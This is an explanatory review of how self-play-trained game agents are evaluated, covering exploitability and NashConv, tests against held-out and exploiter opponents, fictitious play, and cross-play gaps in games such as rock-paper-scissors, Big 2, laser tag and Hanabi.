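# Measuring the exploitability of self-play-trained policies against held-out opponents

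## What a self-play score measures, and what exploitability adds

Self-play trains a game-playing agent against its current self, its own past versions, or other agents that learn alongside it. After each batch of games, a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, towards whatever earned more reward. No human teacher is involved, and only computing time limits the number of practice games. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) traces the method through Go, chess, poker and video games, where it has produced strategies beyond human expertise.

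A policy trained only against itself and related policies learns to do well against them, but MacQueen and Wright (2023) point out in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* that later opponents may behave quite differently. Researchers therefore test such policies against held-out opponents, which played no part in the training. They also try to work out a policy's exploitability, which is how much the most damaging opponent possible could win from it beyond what a perfect player would concede. Both kinds of test help show whether a gain recorded in training is general or holds only against the training opponents.

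### Why a policy ties with its own copy

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Such a game is symmetric if both players choose from the same strategies and the payoff depends only on those strategies, not on which side each player takes. If $u(a,b)$ is what policy $a$ earns on average against policy $b$, then $u(a,b) = -u(b,a)$, as Zhang and colleagues set out. When a policy plays itself, this becomes $u(a,a) = -u(a,a)$, so its average payoff is zero.

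This result does not depend on the quality of $a$. A rock-paper-scissors player that always throws rock breaks even against its copy, and so does a player that nobody can beat. Go and chess give one side the first move, but they become symmetric in the same sense once each agent plays half of its games from each side. A 50 per cent win rate against one's current copy therefore follows from symmetry, and would be the same on the first day of training as on the last.

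The value of comparing a policy with its older versions depends on whether strength in the game is transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Self-play relies on this. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) states the assumption that a policy that beats its immediate predecessor has also improved on all the earlier ones. In a non-transitive game, A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a learner could move from always playing rock to always playing paper, then always scissors, then back to always rock. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, even though the fourth version is identical to the first.

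### Exploitability and NashConv

To get a measure that does not depend on the choice of opponent, game theorists ask about the worst one. The best response to a policy is whichever policy earns the most against it while it stays fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so that neither player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game the equilibrium policies have a further property, which makes the whole approach work. Let $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ now be the payoff to player 1, with player 2 receiving the negative of it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, state the classical result:

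$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; v^*$$

The game value is $v^*$. Player 1 can guarantee at least $v^*$ whatever player 2 does, and player 2 can hold player 1 to at most $v^*$ whatever player 1 does. An equilibrium policy therefore guarantees its player at least the value of the game against any opponent, though it may not win much from a weak one.

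A flawed policy falls short of that guarantee, and the size of the shortfall is what one measures. For a pair of policies $(\pi_1,\pi_2)$, take what a best response gains over the game value against each of them, and add:

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \Big[\max_{\pi_1'} u(\pi_1',\pi_2) - v^*\Big] + \Big[v^* - \min_{\pi_2'} u(\pi_1,\pi_2')\Big]$$

$$\text{Exploitability}(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{NashConv}(\pi_1,\pi_2)$$

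The two $v^*$ terms cancel, so scoring a policy requires only the two best responses, not a solution to the game. Finding those best responses is still hard in a large game. Some papers measure each player's gain from the current payoff instead of from $v^*$, but the sum is the same because the two current payoffs also cancel.

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) use the half-sum for a benchmark of five games and interpret it as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent that plays each seat half of the time. If it is zero, no opponent can do better than tie on average. Averaging over both seats matters because a game can favor one of them. In 3x3 Dark Hex, one of the five games, optimal play guarantees the first player a win, so an opponent that wins only from that seat has not exposed a weakness in the policy.

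### One policy in rock-paper-scissors

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The game is symmetric, its value is 0, and in its only equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability 1/3. Suppose self-play has produced a policy that plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with 0.3 and scissors with 0.2.

Against always-rock, this policy wins when it plays paper and loses when it plays scissors, for an average score of 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. Against always-scissors, it wins with rock and loses with paper, for an average of 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. Against always-paper, it wins with scissors and loses with rock, which it plays most often, for an average of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

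| Opponent | Policy's average score | Opponent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Its own copy | 0 | 0 |
| Always-rock | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Always-scissors | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Panel of always-rock and always-scissors, averaged | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Always-paper | −0.3 | +0.3 |

No opponent does better against the policy than always-paper, because a mixed strategy earns a weighted average of the three pure strategies' payoffs, which cannot exceed the largest of them. A best response therefore gains 0.3 against the policy in either seat, so NashConv is 0.6 and exploitability is 0.3.

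The three tests give quite different results for the same policy. It ties in self-play and profits comfortably against the held-out panel, which is a legitimate test with opponents it never trained against. But it loses 0.3 per game to an opponent that anyone could think of after watching a few rounds. The panel result is correct for the two opponents it covers, but both happen to lose to a player who throws too much rock.

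### Units: a factor of two, and win rates

Published figures do not all follow the convention above. *Student of Games* (2021), *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) and *OpenSpiel* (2019), which introduced a software library for research on games, define exploitability as half the sum. But Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues use the full sum in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and note that it is called exploitability when there are two players. *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) also uses the word for the full sum. By that definition, the policy in the table has an exploitability of 0.6. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) instead defines exploitability for one player's strategy at a time, as the best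 response's payoff minus the game value. This equals the half-sum in a symmetric game with the same policy in both seats, but the two can differ otherwise.

When Walton and Lisy (2021) tried to reproduce a set of published results in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, they found that some of the original papers reported exploitability and others NashConv, so they used the half-sum for everything. The two measures can be confused even within a single paper. Timbers and colleagues define exploitability as NashConv divided by the number of players, but they give the exploitability of an agent they trained on Leduc poker (a toy poker with a six-card deck) as 4.78, which their table lists as its NashConv.

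Win rates need their own conversion. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the two players' payoffs add up to 1 instead of 0, and the formula in *OpenSpiel* subtracts that constant before halving. An opponent that wins 80 per cent of its games from each seat then has a gain of (0.8 + 0.8 − 1)/2 = 0.3. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the same opponent's gain is 0.6, or 1.2 without the halving. Two papers can therefore report numbers that differ by a factor of four for the same policy.

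### What one opponent can prove

The definition yields a rule that carries over to games far too large for an exact calculation. Take any opponent $q$ whatever and let it play against a fixed policy $\pi$ in a symmetric game, where the value is zero. Since the best response is the maximum over all opponents,

$$u(q,\pi) \;\le\; \max_{q'} u(q',\pi) \;=\; \text{Exploitability}(\pi).$$

The gain of any single opponent is a lower bound on exploitability. In the example, always-rock gives a bound of −0.1, which is useless because exploitability is never negative, while always-paper gives 0.3, which is the exact exploitability. If the game is not symmetric, $q$ has to play from both seats, and its gain is the average of the two.

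Every held-out test in the literature is an attempt to raise this bound. A fixed outside opponent, such as an older program, was not designed with the policy in mind, so it finds a weakness only by luck. An exploiter is an opponent trained or built to beat one frozen policy by targeting its weaknesses. Training one is an ordinary single-agent learning problem because the frozen policy is part of the environment. Timbers and colleagues use this to get bounds in games where an exact best response is infeasible to compute.

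General playing strength is a poor basis for ranking these opponents, because a strong player can still fail to exploit a policy's weaknesses. Timbers and colleagues matched the same Leduc agent against CFR+, an algorithm that computes near-equilibrium strategies. CFR+ won 0.72 per game, which they report was 30 per cent of the most any opponent could have won against the agent. CFR+ is close to unbeatable in Leduc poker, but it does not adapt to the agent's particular mistakes. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case. The optimal player picks each move at random a third of the time and ties on average with every policy, however bad, so its results cannot reveal a policy's weaknesses.

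A lower bound on exploitability can show that a policy has a weakness but not that it is sound, because an exploiter may fail only because its search was poor. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against a chess agent at several stages of its development. The exploiters beat the version from 50,000 training batches but had no success against versions from 100,000 batches on. They explain that the exploiter started from random play and never won a game, so it had nothing to learn from. The full chess agent was not especially strong either, as it could beat level 5 of the chess engine Stockfish but no higher level.

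Averages over a panel deserve more suspicion than they usually get. Strictly, the panel's mean gain is the gain of one more opponent, the one that picks a panel member at random before each game, so it cannot exceed exploitability either. But it is a looser bound than the best panel member provides, and it can bury a losing match-up under several winning ones. Add always-paper to the panel in the example. The opponents' gains are now −0.1, −0.2 and +0.3, and their mean is exactly zero. The panel contains the most damaging opponent there is, and the average reports a tie. The largest gain of any member, 0.3, is the informative number. Nor does the policy's own mean score set a floor under its results, so the original +0.15 was never a safety margin. (With real data the largest gain needs some care too. Each gain is an estimate from a finite number of games, and picking the highest of many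 noisy estimates favours lucky ones, so the winning exploiter should play a fresh set of games.)

Exploitability also has a weakness as a measure of strength, because a strong program and a very weak one can be equally exploitable. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are maximally exploitable. It is therefore useful to know how much training or search an exploiter needed, as well as how much it won.

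### Why self-play can go round in circles

Most of this testing is needed because self-play does not always bring a policy closer to equilibrium, mainly in games with hidden information, which in the technical sense includes simultaneous moves. Against a fixed opponent, there is always a best response that involves no randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to too much rock is always paper. But an opponent who can prepare for paper will play scissors, and the best response to scissors is rock. Optimal play requires a random mix of moves, and improving only against the latest opponent keeps pulling the learner away from that mix. Rudolph and colleagues note that some value-based algorithms cannot represent a randomised policy, and that policy-gradient methods can, but tend in their plain form to cycle or diverge. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) extends the point to symmetric zero-sum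 games whose equilibrium uses every strategy. In these games, a broad class of "no-regret" learning dynamics, in which the learner's average result comes to match that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, keeps returning close to its starting point.

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) shows that a sequence of policies, each a best response to the last, can fail to settle even in a game where both players see everything. If the sequence does settle, the result is a Nash equilibrium, because each policy is then a best response to the other.

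Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, fixes this by changing what the learner responds to. In each round, every player computes a best response to the average of all the opponent's past policies, then adds that response to its own average. In rock-paper-scissors, the average settles even though the latest policy keeps cycling. If both players start with rock and choose the new move whenever two are equally good, they play rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times and paper three times. After these twelve rounds, each player has used rock four times, paper five times and scissors three times. A best response to that average gains only 1/12 per game, whereas scissors would beat the latest policy, paper, in every game.

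This works for two reasons. Each new response shifts the average less, the twelfth by a twelfth and the thousandth by a thousandth, so the swings die down. The average also includes all past play, so a habit that an opponent could punish remains in the average until later play has balanced it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, Heinrich and Silver (2016) cite the proofs that the averages converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games and in certain games with more players. Their neural version trains one network to approximate the best response and another to imitate the agent's own past behaviour. When they let the second network learn only from a window of recent play, training on Leduc poker diverged.

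The convergence guarantee applies only to the idealised procedure, with good enough best responses and an accurate average. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) describes the convergence as extremely slow in practice. Plain self-play does not necessarily cycle, either. Rudolph and colleagues found that well-tuned policy-gradient methods, which reward some randomness and limit the size of each update, did at least as well on their benchmark as the algorithms they tested that derive from fictitious play. One has to measure whether a given run has cycled or converged.

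### More than two players, or shared interests

All of this depends on the two players having exactly opposed interests, so that the opponent that earns the most also does the most harm. MacQueen and Wright use a small coordination game to show that these can otherwise be different opponents. Two players each choose a or b, and both receive 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. One self-play run can settle on a and another on b, and each player then scores 1 with its own training partner. If a player from the first run is paired with one from the second, both get 0, but neither has exploited the other. The best response to an a-player is to play a, which gives both players 1, whereas the most harmful partner plays b and gets 0 itself.

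An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game is safe against any opponent, but this guarantee can fail when there is a third player, even if the payoffs still sum to zero. In another of MacQueen and Wright's examples, players 1 and 2 can attack either each other or player 0, who can relax or defend. It is an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while the others attack each other, since neither attacker gains by switching targets alone. If both switch to player 0 together, however, player 0 loses twice the stake of a single attack. Player 0's equilibrium policy is therefore safe only while the others stay close to their own equilibrium strategies. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) reports the same problem in training runs. In two simple symmetric zero-sum games with more than two players, none of the self-play variants tested consistently secured an equal share in the worst case. Some runs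 settled on the wrong one of several equilibria. In the game with a single equilibrium, the equilibrium strategy itself lost against the strategy the other players were using.

Self-play can still work in such games. MacQueen and Wright point to programs that beat professionals at multiplayer Texas hold'em without any theoretical guarantee. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest this may be because the strategies self-play reaches there behave almost as if each pair of players were in a separate two-player game. For the general case, they propose a broader measure called vulnerability, which is a player's payoff with the strategies it learned alongside, minus its payoff with the worst group of new opponents from a stated set. In the rock-paper-scissors example, with every opponent allowed, vulnerability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3, the same as exploitability. In other games, it depends on whether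 the set includes every possible opponent or only agents that also came out of self-play.

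## A territory-painting game: self-play scores that hid a collapse

Territory Paint Wars is a 2026 game in which two agents compete for the tiles of a 10 by 10 grid over 250 steps. Its developer, working alone on a personal computer, used it to study why self-play training fails and reported the results in a preprint. In one training run, the agent's win rate against a player that moves uniformly at random fell from 73.5 per cent after 8,000 games to 21.6 per cent after 12,000, while its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50 per cent throughout.

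Both agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO plays a batch of games with the current policy, makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely, and stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has moved by a set proportion, often 20 per cent. The two agents have separate networks, so symmetry does not guarantee a 50 per cent win rate, as it would if a policy played a copy of itself. Pink would win more often if it learned faster than green. A steady 50 per cent means that neither agent is pulling ahead, which also happens when both get worse at the same rate.

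An earlier agent had also performed badly. After 84,000 episodes of training, it won only 26.8 per cent of its games against the random player, which is worse than an agent that had learned nothing should do. The developer traced this to five faults in the implementation. At every step, the agent received its running total of "locks", a scoring feature, as a new bonus, which swamped the other rewards. There was no separate reward for winning, the network received raw inputs on very different scales, the code detected wins incorrectly, and the result of a 250-step game had little influence on how the agent learned its opening moves. The developer fixed all five faults before the run that collapsed.

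### Why the collapsed pair was not at equilibrium

The developer describes the collapsed pair as a Nash equilibrium in which each agent has specialised to the other. The results rule this out unless many games were draws, because an equilibrium policy would at least break even with the random player. Green was winning about half of its games against pink and could have won up to 78.4 per cent by moving at random. Pink could have broken even with the random player only if at least 56.8 per cent of their games were draws.

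The agents trained on a reward that counted tiles and locks as well as the final result, so an equilibrium for that reward may not be an equilibrium for winning. But a policy that loses this badly to random moves is unlikely to be at either equilibrium. More likely, neither agent learned to exploit the other's mistakes, even though almost any change of play would have exploited them.

The random player's results also give a lower bound on exploitability. Scoring a win as 1 and a loss as 0, with no draws, its gain at episode 12,000 was 0.784 − 0.5 = 0.284, out of a possible 0.5. At episode 8,000 its gain was −0.235, which gives no useful bound.

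### The remedy put the test opponent into training

The developer's remedy, opponent mixing, replaces the learning partner with the random player in 20 per cent of episodes, which takes one extra condition in the training code. With this change, ten runs with different random seeds averaged a win rate of 77.1 per cent against the random player after 12,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points.

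The developer counts this as restored generalisation, but the random player was by then a training opponent. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a test suite for populations of learning agents, lets agents practise in the game environment as much as they like, but they must never have met the background players they face in the test. The random player satisfied that rule in the run that collapsed, but not in the ten runs with mixing. The 77.1 per cent therefore measures how well the agents handle an opponent they had each met about 2,400 times. It isn't a high score for a familiar opponent, since the agents failed to win almost a quarter of their games against a player that ignores the board.

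*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of improving strategies for a capture-the-flag game, and shows how far results on familiar opponents can mislead. In its experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrites a strategy's code and keeps the versions that score well. This is not self-play in the usual sense, but the test has the control that Territory Paint Wars lacks. Five of the ten benchmark opponents were available during the search, and the other five appeared only in progress checks and the final evaluation. A method called ShinkaEvolve won 78.0 per cent of games against the seen opponents and 34.2 per cent against the unseen ones.

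Part of that gap could mean that the unseen opponents were simply stronger. The comparison with a second method deals with this objection. FAMOU, which Li and colleagues developed, adds its own best strategies to the pool of opponents as it goes. It won 61.7 per cent against the unseen opponents, and its overall average of 68.0 per cent implies about 74 per cent against the seen ones. A test on seen opponents alone would therefore have put ShinkaEvolve slightly ahead, when it was far behind against new ones. (Each figure averages three runs, and FAMOU used more computing time per run, so the size of its advantage is less certain than the change in ranking.)

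Testing the Territory Paint Wars agents against new opponents would have taken little extra work. Pairing the ten runs with mixing against each other would have given 45 match-ups between agents that had never met in training.

### How much rests on a single run

Ten runs support the remedy, but the evidence for the collapse is a single run with random seed 42. The developer also used seed 42 to test removing one correction while keeping the others, including opponent mixing.

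| Training run | Runs | Win rate against the random player |
|---|---|---|
| Five faults repaired, no mixing, episode 8,000 | 1 | 73.5% |
| The same run at episode 12,000 | 1 | 21.6% |
| With mixing, episode 12,000 | 10 | 77.1% on average |
| With mixing, seed 42 only | 1 | 93.9% |
| With mixing, no reward for winning | 1 | 87.1% |
| With mixing, raw inputs | 1 | 12.6% |
| With mixing, simpler credit for early moves | 1 | 9.6% |

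The 52-point drop is too large to be explained by luck in the test games. The developer puts the error on a win rate from 100 games at about 10 points either way, and *ShuttleArena* (2026), a project on self-play in simulated badminton, gives a similar margin of about 7 points for 200 rallies. But these margins describe one trained agent, and a second training run might have turned out quite differently. Even with mixing, the results of runs that differed only in their seed had a standard deviation of 12.6 points. One run therefore can't show how often pure self-play collapses in this game. Nine more runs without mixing would have taken about 51 hours at the developer's reported speed of about 35 episodes a minute.

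Comparing seed 42's 93.9 per cent with 21.6 per cent also overstates the benefit of mixing, because 93.9 is the highest result the developer reports for any run with mixing, while 21.6 comes from the only run without it. The average of 77.1 per cent is a fairer figure, and it is only 3.6 points above what the unmixed run had reached at episode 8,000. Stopping that run early would have worked about as well, though the developer would have needed an outside test to know when to stop.

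The agents in the last two rows of the table met the random player in a fifth of their training games, yet lost to it more heavily than the agent that never trained against it. A score far below 50 per cent is therefore not a sure sign that two agents have over-specialised to each other, because a fault in the learning process can produce the same score. In the run with raw inputs, the self-play win rate rose to between 97 and 100 per cent by episode 8,400, which looks like rapid progress, but the agent won 12.6 per cent of its games against the random player.

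PPO can also collapse without an opponent. Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024), in *No Representation, No Trust*, saw performance collapse in three of six Atari games and three of four simulated movement tasks, with five runs per setting. The units in the last hidden layer stopped responding, until the network gave nearly the same probability to every action in every situation. Their networks had no normalisation layers, which may have made them more fragile. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier findings that PPO eventually collapses in long training, and sooner when the task keeps changing, as it does when an opponent is learning. They say researchers do not agree on the cause.

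The collapse Moalla and colleagues describe does not quite fit the painting game. An agent that gave every action nearly the same probability would play like the random player and win about half the games against it, well above 21.6 per cent. Further training against the random player alone could separate this explanation from over-specialisation. If the pink agent had only over-specialised, its win rate should recover quickly, whereas Moalla and colleagues found that their collapsed networks had lost the capacity to learn and could not recover.

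Evidence from another game supports over-specialisation. *PillagerBench* (2025) describes an experiment in which TactiCrafter, a team of language-model agents, played 20 consecutive episodes of a Minecraft contest against an identical team. The researchers tested it against the built-in opponents every five episodes. TactiCrafter came to rely on its own strategies and did worse when it suddenly faced a different one. This did not happen in the Mushroom War scenario, where an opponent can do little to hinder the other team, and where self-play could even improve TactiCrafter's results. We would expect this difference if adapting to a particular opponent causes the decline, but each test used only one episode per built-in opponent.

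### Big 2: when the current policy was the better training partner

Evidence from a card game points the other way on whether agents need varied opponents. The 2026 paper *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* compares several training schemes for a four-player game in which each player starts with 13 cards and tries to be the first to get rid of them. Each loser then loses one point per card left in their hand, and the winner gains the total.

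In current-policy self-play, one PPO network plays all four seats. In checkpoint self-play, the learner's opponents come from a mixture of the current policy and up to 20 saved earlier versions. A third scheme gives the learner the same fixed opponent in every other seat. The researchers tested the trained policies against three simple programs. The first plays random legal moves. The second, greedy, always plays its weakest legal combination. The third, Smart, follows hand-written rules that favour shedding many cards, keeping useful combinations together and holding back the 2s, the highest cards in the game.

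Current-policy self-play did slightly better than checkpoint self-play against these opponents, and better than fixed-opponent training. All three programs were held out for the two self-play schemes, because the current policy or one of its earlier versions played every seat in training. For fixed-opponent training, any test against the program used in training is not a held-out test.

The researchers' explanation is that training was short, so games against old versions that the policy could already beat were partly wasted. But a slight advantage might come from extra training data instead of the choice of opponent. Each batch contained 64 full games under every PPO scheme, but only seats that the learner controlled supplied training data. Current-policy self-play learned from all four seats, so it could collect up to four times as many decisions from the same number of games.

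Older results suggest that training against varied opponents helps. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated ants and humanoids to race and wrestle. When the agents always faced the latest opponent, one pulled ahead early and the other never caught up. Training against randomly chosen old versions was more stable and produced more robust policies. This imbalance is less likely in Big 2, where a single network plays every seat. In *ShuttleArena*, policies trained after a switch to more varied opponents beat many of the earlier ones, but they had also trained for longer and may have trained against some of those earlier policies.

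The Big 2 result shows that a policy can quickly learn to beat three simple programs, and none of this makes that result wrong. But those programs do not adapt, so a policy could beat all of them despite a regular habit that an adaptive opponent could exploit. With four players, even an equilibrium policy would have no general performance guarantee. The researchers suggest matches between separately trained agents to find weaknesses that their tests missed.

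### What a random opponent can detect

After opponent mixing, the random player's average gain in Territory Paint Wars was 0.229 − 0.5 = −0.271, again assuming no draws. The true exploitability of those agents could be as low as 0 or as high as 0.5, the value for a policy that loses every game to its best response. A random player seldom follows up an advantage or repeats a move that worked, so it does not exploit most of the agents' habits.

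A random opponent is still useful for detecting a collapse. A hundred games against it at each checkpoint would have revealed the fall from 73.5 to 21.6 per cent, which the self-play score did not show at all. That many games could not reliably distinguish an agent at 73.5 per cent from one at 77.1. If the developer also uses those games to decide which checkpoint to keep, the final test needs a different opponent, because the policy was selected partly on its results against the random player.

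## Laser tag and Hanabi: pairing agents from separate training runs

The Big 2 researchers suggested matches between separately trained agents, a test called cross-play. It needs no outside program or human players. Researchers run the same training code several times with different random seeds, so each run starts from different network weights and sees different games. They then pair agents from different runs, so each agent meets held-out players about as skilled as the ones it trained with.

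### Building the matrix

Lanctot and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs in 2017 to measure how far agents overfit to the agents they learn with. In their laser tag game, two agents move around a small grid and see only part of it. An agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, and the tagged agent returns to a random starting position. The tagged agent loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum.

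Each run trained a player 1 and a player 2 together. The matrix has a row for each run's player 1 and a column for each run's player 2. Every combination played 100 games, and each cell records the two players' average combined score. The diagonal shows the scores of pairs that trained together, and the other cells show the scores of pairs from two runs that differed only in their seed.

On the smallest map, the diagonal cells averaged 30.44 and the others 20.03. The researchers express the difference as a share of the diagonal score:

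$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D} = \frac{30.44 - 20.03}{30.44} = 0.342$$

Pairs of agents from separate training runs scored 34.2 per cent less than pairs that had trained together. The gap was wider on larger maps, where the agents could see less of the game.

| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss | Population method: together | Population method: apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
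| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 28.20 | 26.63 | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 27.00 | 23.45 | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 18.72 | 15.90 | 15.0% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 139.70 | 138.74 | 0.7% |
| Finding a path | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | 90.15 | 91.49 | below 0 |

(The losses are the published ones. For the middle map, the published averages actually give 60.7 and 13.1 per cent.)

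Two variants of the game showed almost no gap. In one, the agents collect apples, and in the other, both have to reach their destinations. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that neither task requires coordination, so it matters little who the other agent is.

The right-hand columns show their population method, a parallel version of policy-space response oracles, which trains each policy against a mixture of others. It cut the loss on the smallest map to 5.5 per cent. The improvement was real because the score with strangers rose from 20.03 to 26.63, while the score with training partners fell by only about two points. In the path-finding game, the same method removed a small gap but lowered the score with strangers from 106.32 to 91.49. A small gap can therefore accompany worse play, so readers need to check the off-diagonal score as well.

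The combined score also does not show how the agents divided the points. A total of 20 could mean ten tags each, or eighteen for one agent and two for the other. The 34.2 per cent loss shows that the agents had adapted to their partners, but it does not measure how much an opponent could gain by exploiting them.

### How Hanabi agents end up with private codes

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team builds five coloured stacks, each from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. A player can use one of a limited supply of hints to point out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. Because hints are scarce, strong teams give them extra meanings, so that a hint about blue might also mean "play your newest card". The rules do not favour any particular set of meanings, and *The Hanabi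 Challenge* (2019) reports that training runs with similar final scores can learn very different ones.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much performance drops when Hanabi agents from separate training runs play together. For each of four training methods, they trained twelve agents (four network designs with three seeds each) and ran 10,000 games per pairing. The base method, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), was the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi at the time.

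| Training method | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra task, predicting which cards are playable | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores all lie within 0.16 points of each other, while the cross-play scores range from 2.52 to 22.07. In one pairing of SAD agents, the first used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but the second took it to mean "play your second card".

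Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to explain the problem. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If both pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of nine levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine better levers, and which one depends on chance in training. Two separately trained agents therefore match about one time in nine, for an average score of about 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both pulled the tenth lever, but self-play never settles on it because it gives slightly less than the others.

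Other-Play changes the training objective to remove the arbitrary choice. If $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$ is the team's expected score, the agent maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In the lever game, this means shuffling the nine equal levers. A policy of always pulling lever 1 now scores 1/9, because the partner's copy of that policy may pull any of the nine. A policy of always pulling the 0.9 lever still scores 0.9, because no relabelling moves it.

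Hanabi has 120 such relabellings, one for each ordering of the five colours. During training, each agent sees its own random recolouring of the cards, so a code that depends on blue fails when the partner sees the same hint as red. Codes that treat all colours alike still work. For example, one agent trained with SAD and Other-Play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and it was the worst partner for the best agent in its group. The designer also has to supply the symmetries, though *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) relaxes this requirement by having agents discover useful relabellings themselves.

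Training against a varied population worked in laser tag but did not solve this problem in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues tried it, along with a hierarchy of reasoning levels (the idea behind Lanctot and colleagues' method), and neither produced high cross-play scores. They point out that both would also fail in the lever game. A population that trains together can agree on one of the nine levers, just as a single pair can.

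### Newer results: a randomness setting and unfamiliar kitchens

Much of the Hanabi gap depends on one ordinary training setting, the entropy coefficient, which controls how strongly training rewards an agent for keeping its choices random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained standard PPO agents with different entropy coefficients in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*. After training, the agents always took their most probable action.

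| Players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

With two players, the higher setting lowered the self-play score by 0.03 points and raised the cross-play score by nine. Tuning on self-play scores alone would have led to the lower setting, which with four players produced agents that scored almost nothing when paired with agents from other training runs.

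A small game shows why randomness helps. Two players choose among three actions. They earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. Against a partner who picks evenly among the three actions, the first and second actions each earn (2 − 2 + 1)/3 = 1/3 on average, while the third always earns 1. A large enough entropy bonus keeps both players close to an even mix, so the third action becomes the most probable in every run.

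In Yokai, a newer cooperative benchmark, Forkel and colleagues needed so much randomness to close the gap that the agents could no longer learn effectively. Each Hanabi result comes from only four seeds, because training one seed took more than 40 hours with two players and more than 80 with four.

The number of pairings can make cross-play evidence look stronger than it is. Ten runs give 45 pairings but only ten independent agents, and one weak agent lowers the score in nine of those pairings. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) therefore use each seed in only one cross-seed pairing when estimating the error for a given implementation.

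A cross-play gap can also arise without conflicting codes. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten PPO agents on each of five layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes in a shared kitchen. Two layouts showed almost no gap, but on Counter Circuit the average score fell from 163 in self-play to 59 in cross-play.

They suspected that an unfamiliar partner's slightly different moves or timing put the agent in situations it had never seen. To test this, they collected game positions from cross-play matches and started further self-play from them. Each agent still trained only with itself, so it could not develop a shared code with the others.

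| Layout | Gap after ordinary self-play | Gap with added starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar positions. The Forced Coordination results fit that conclusion well, but 71 points of the gap remained on Coordination Ring. The test was also slightly easier than ordinary cross-play, because the agents had practised from positions that their future test partners had helped to create. The cause of the gap affects how to improve the agents, because practising from a wider range of positions can reduce unfamiliarity but cannot ensure that two agents choose the same code when several are equally good.

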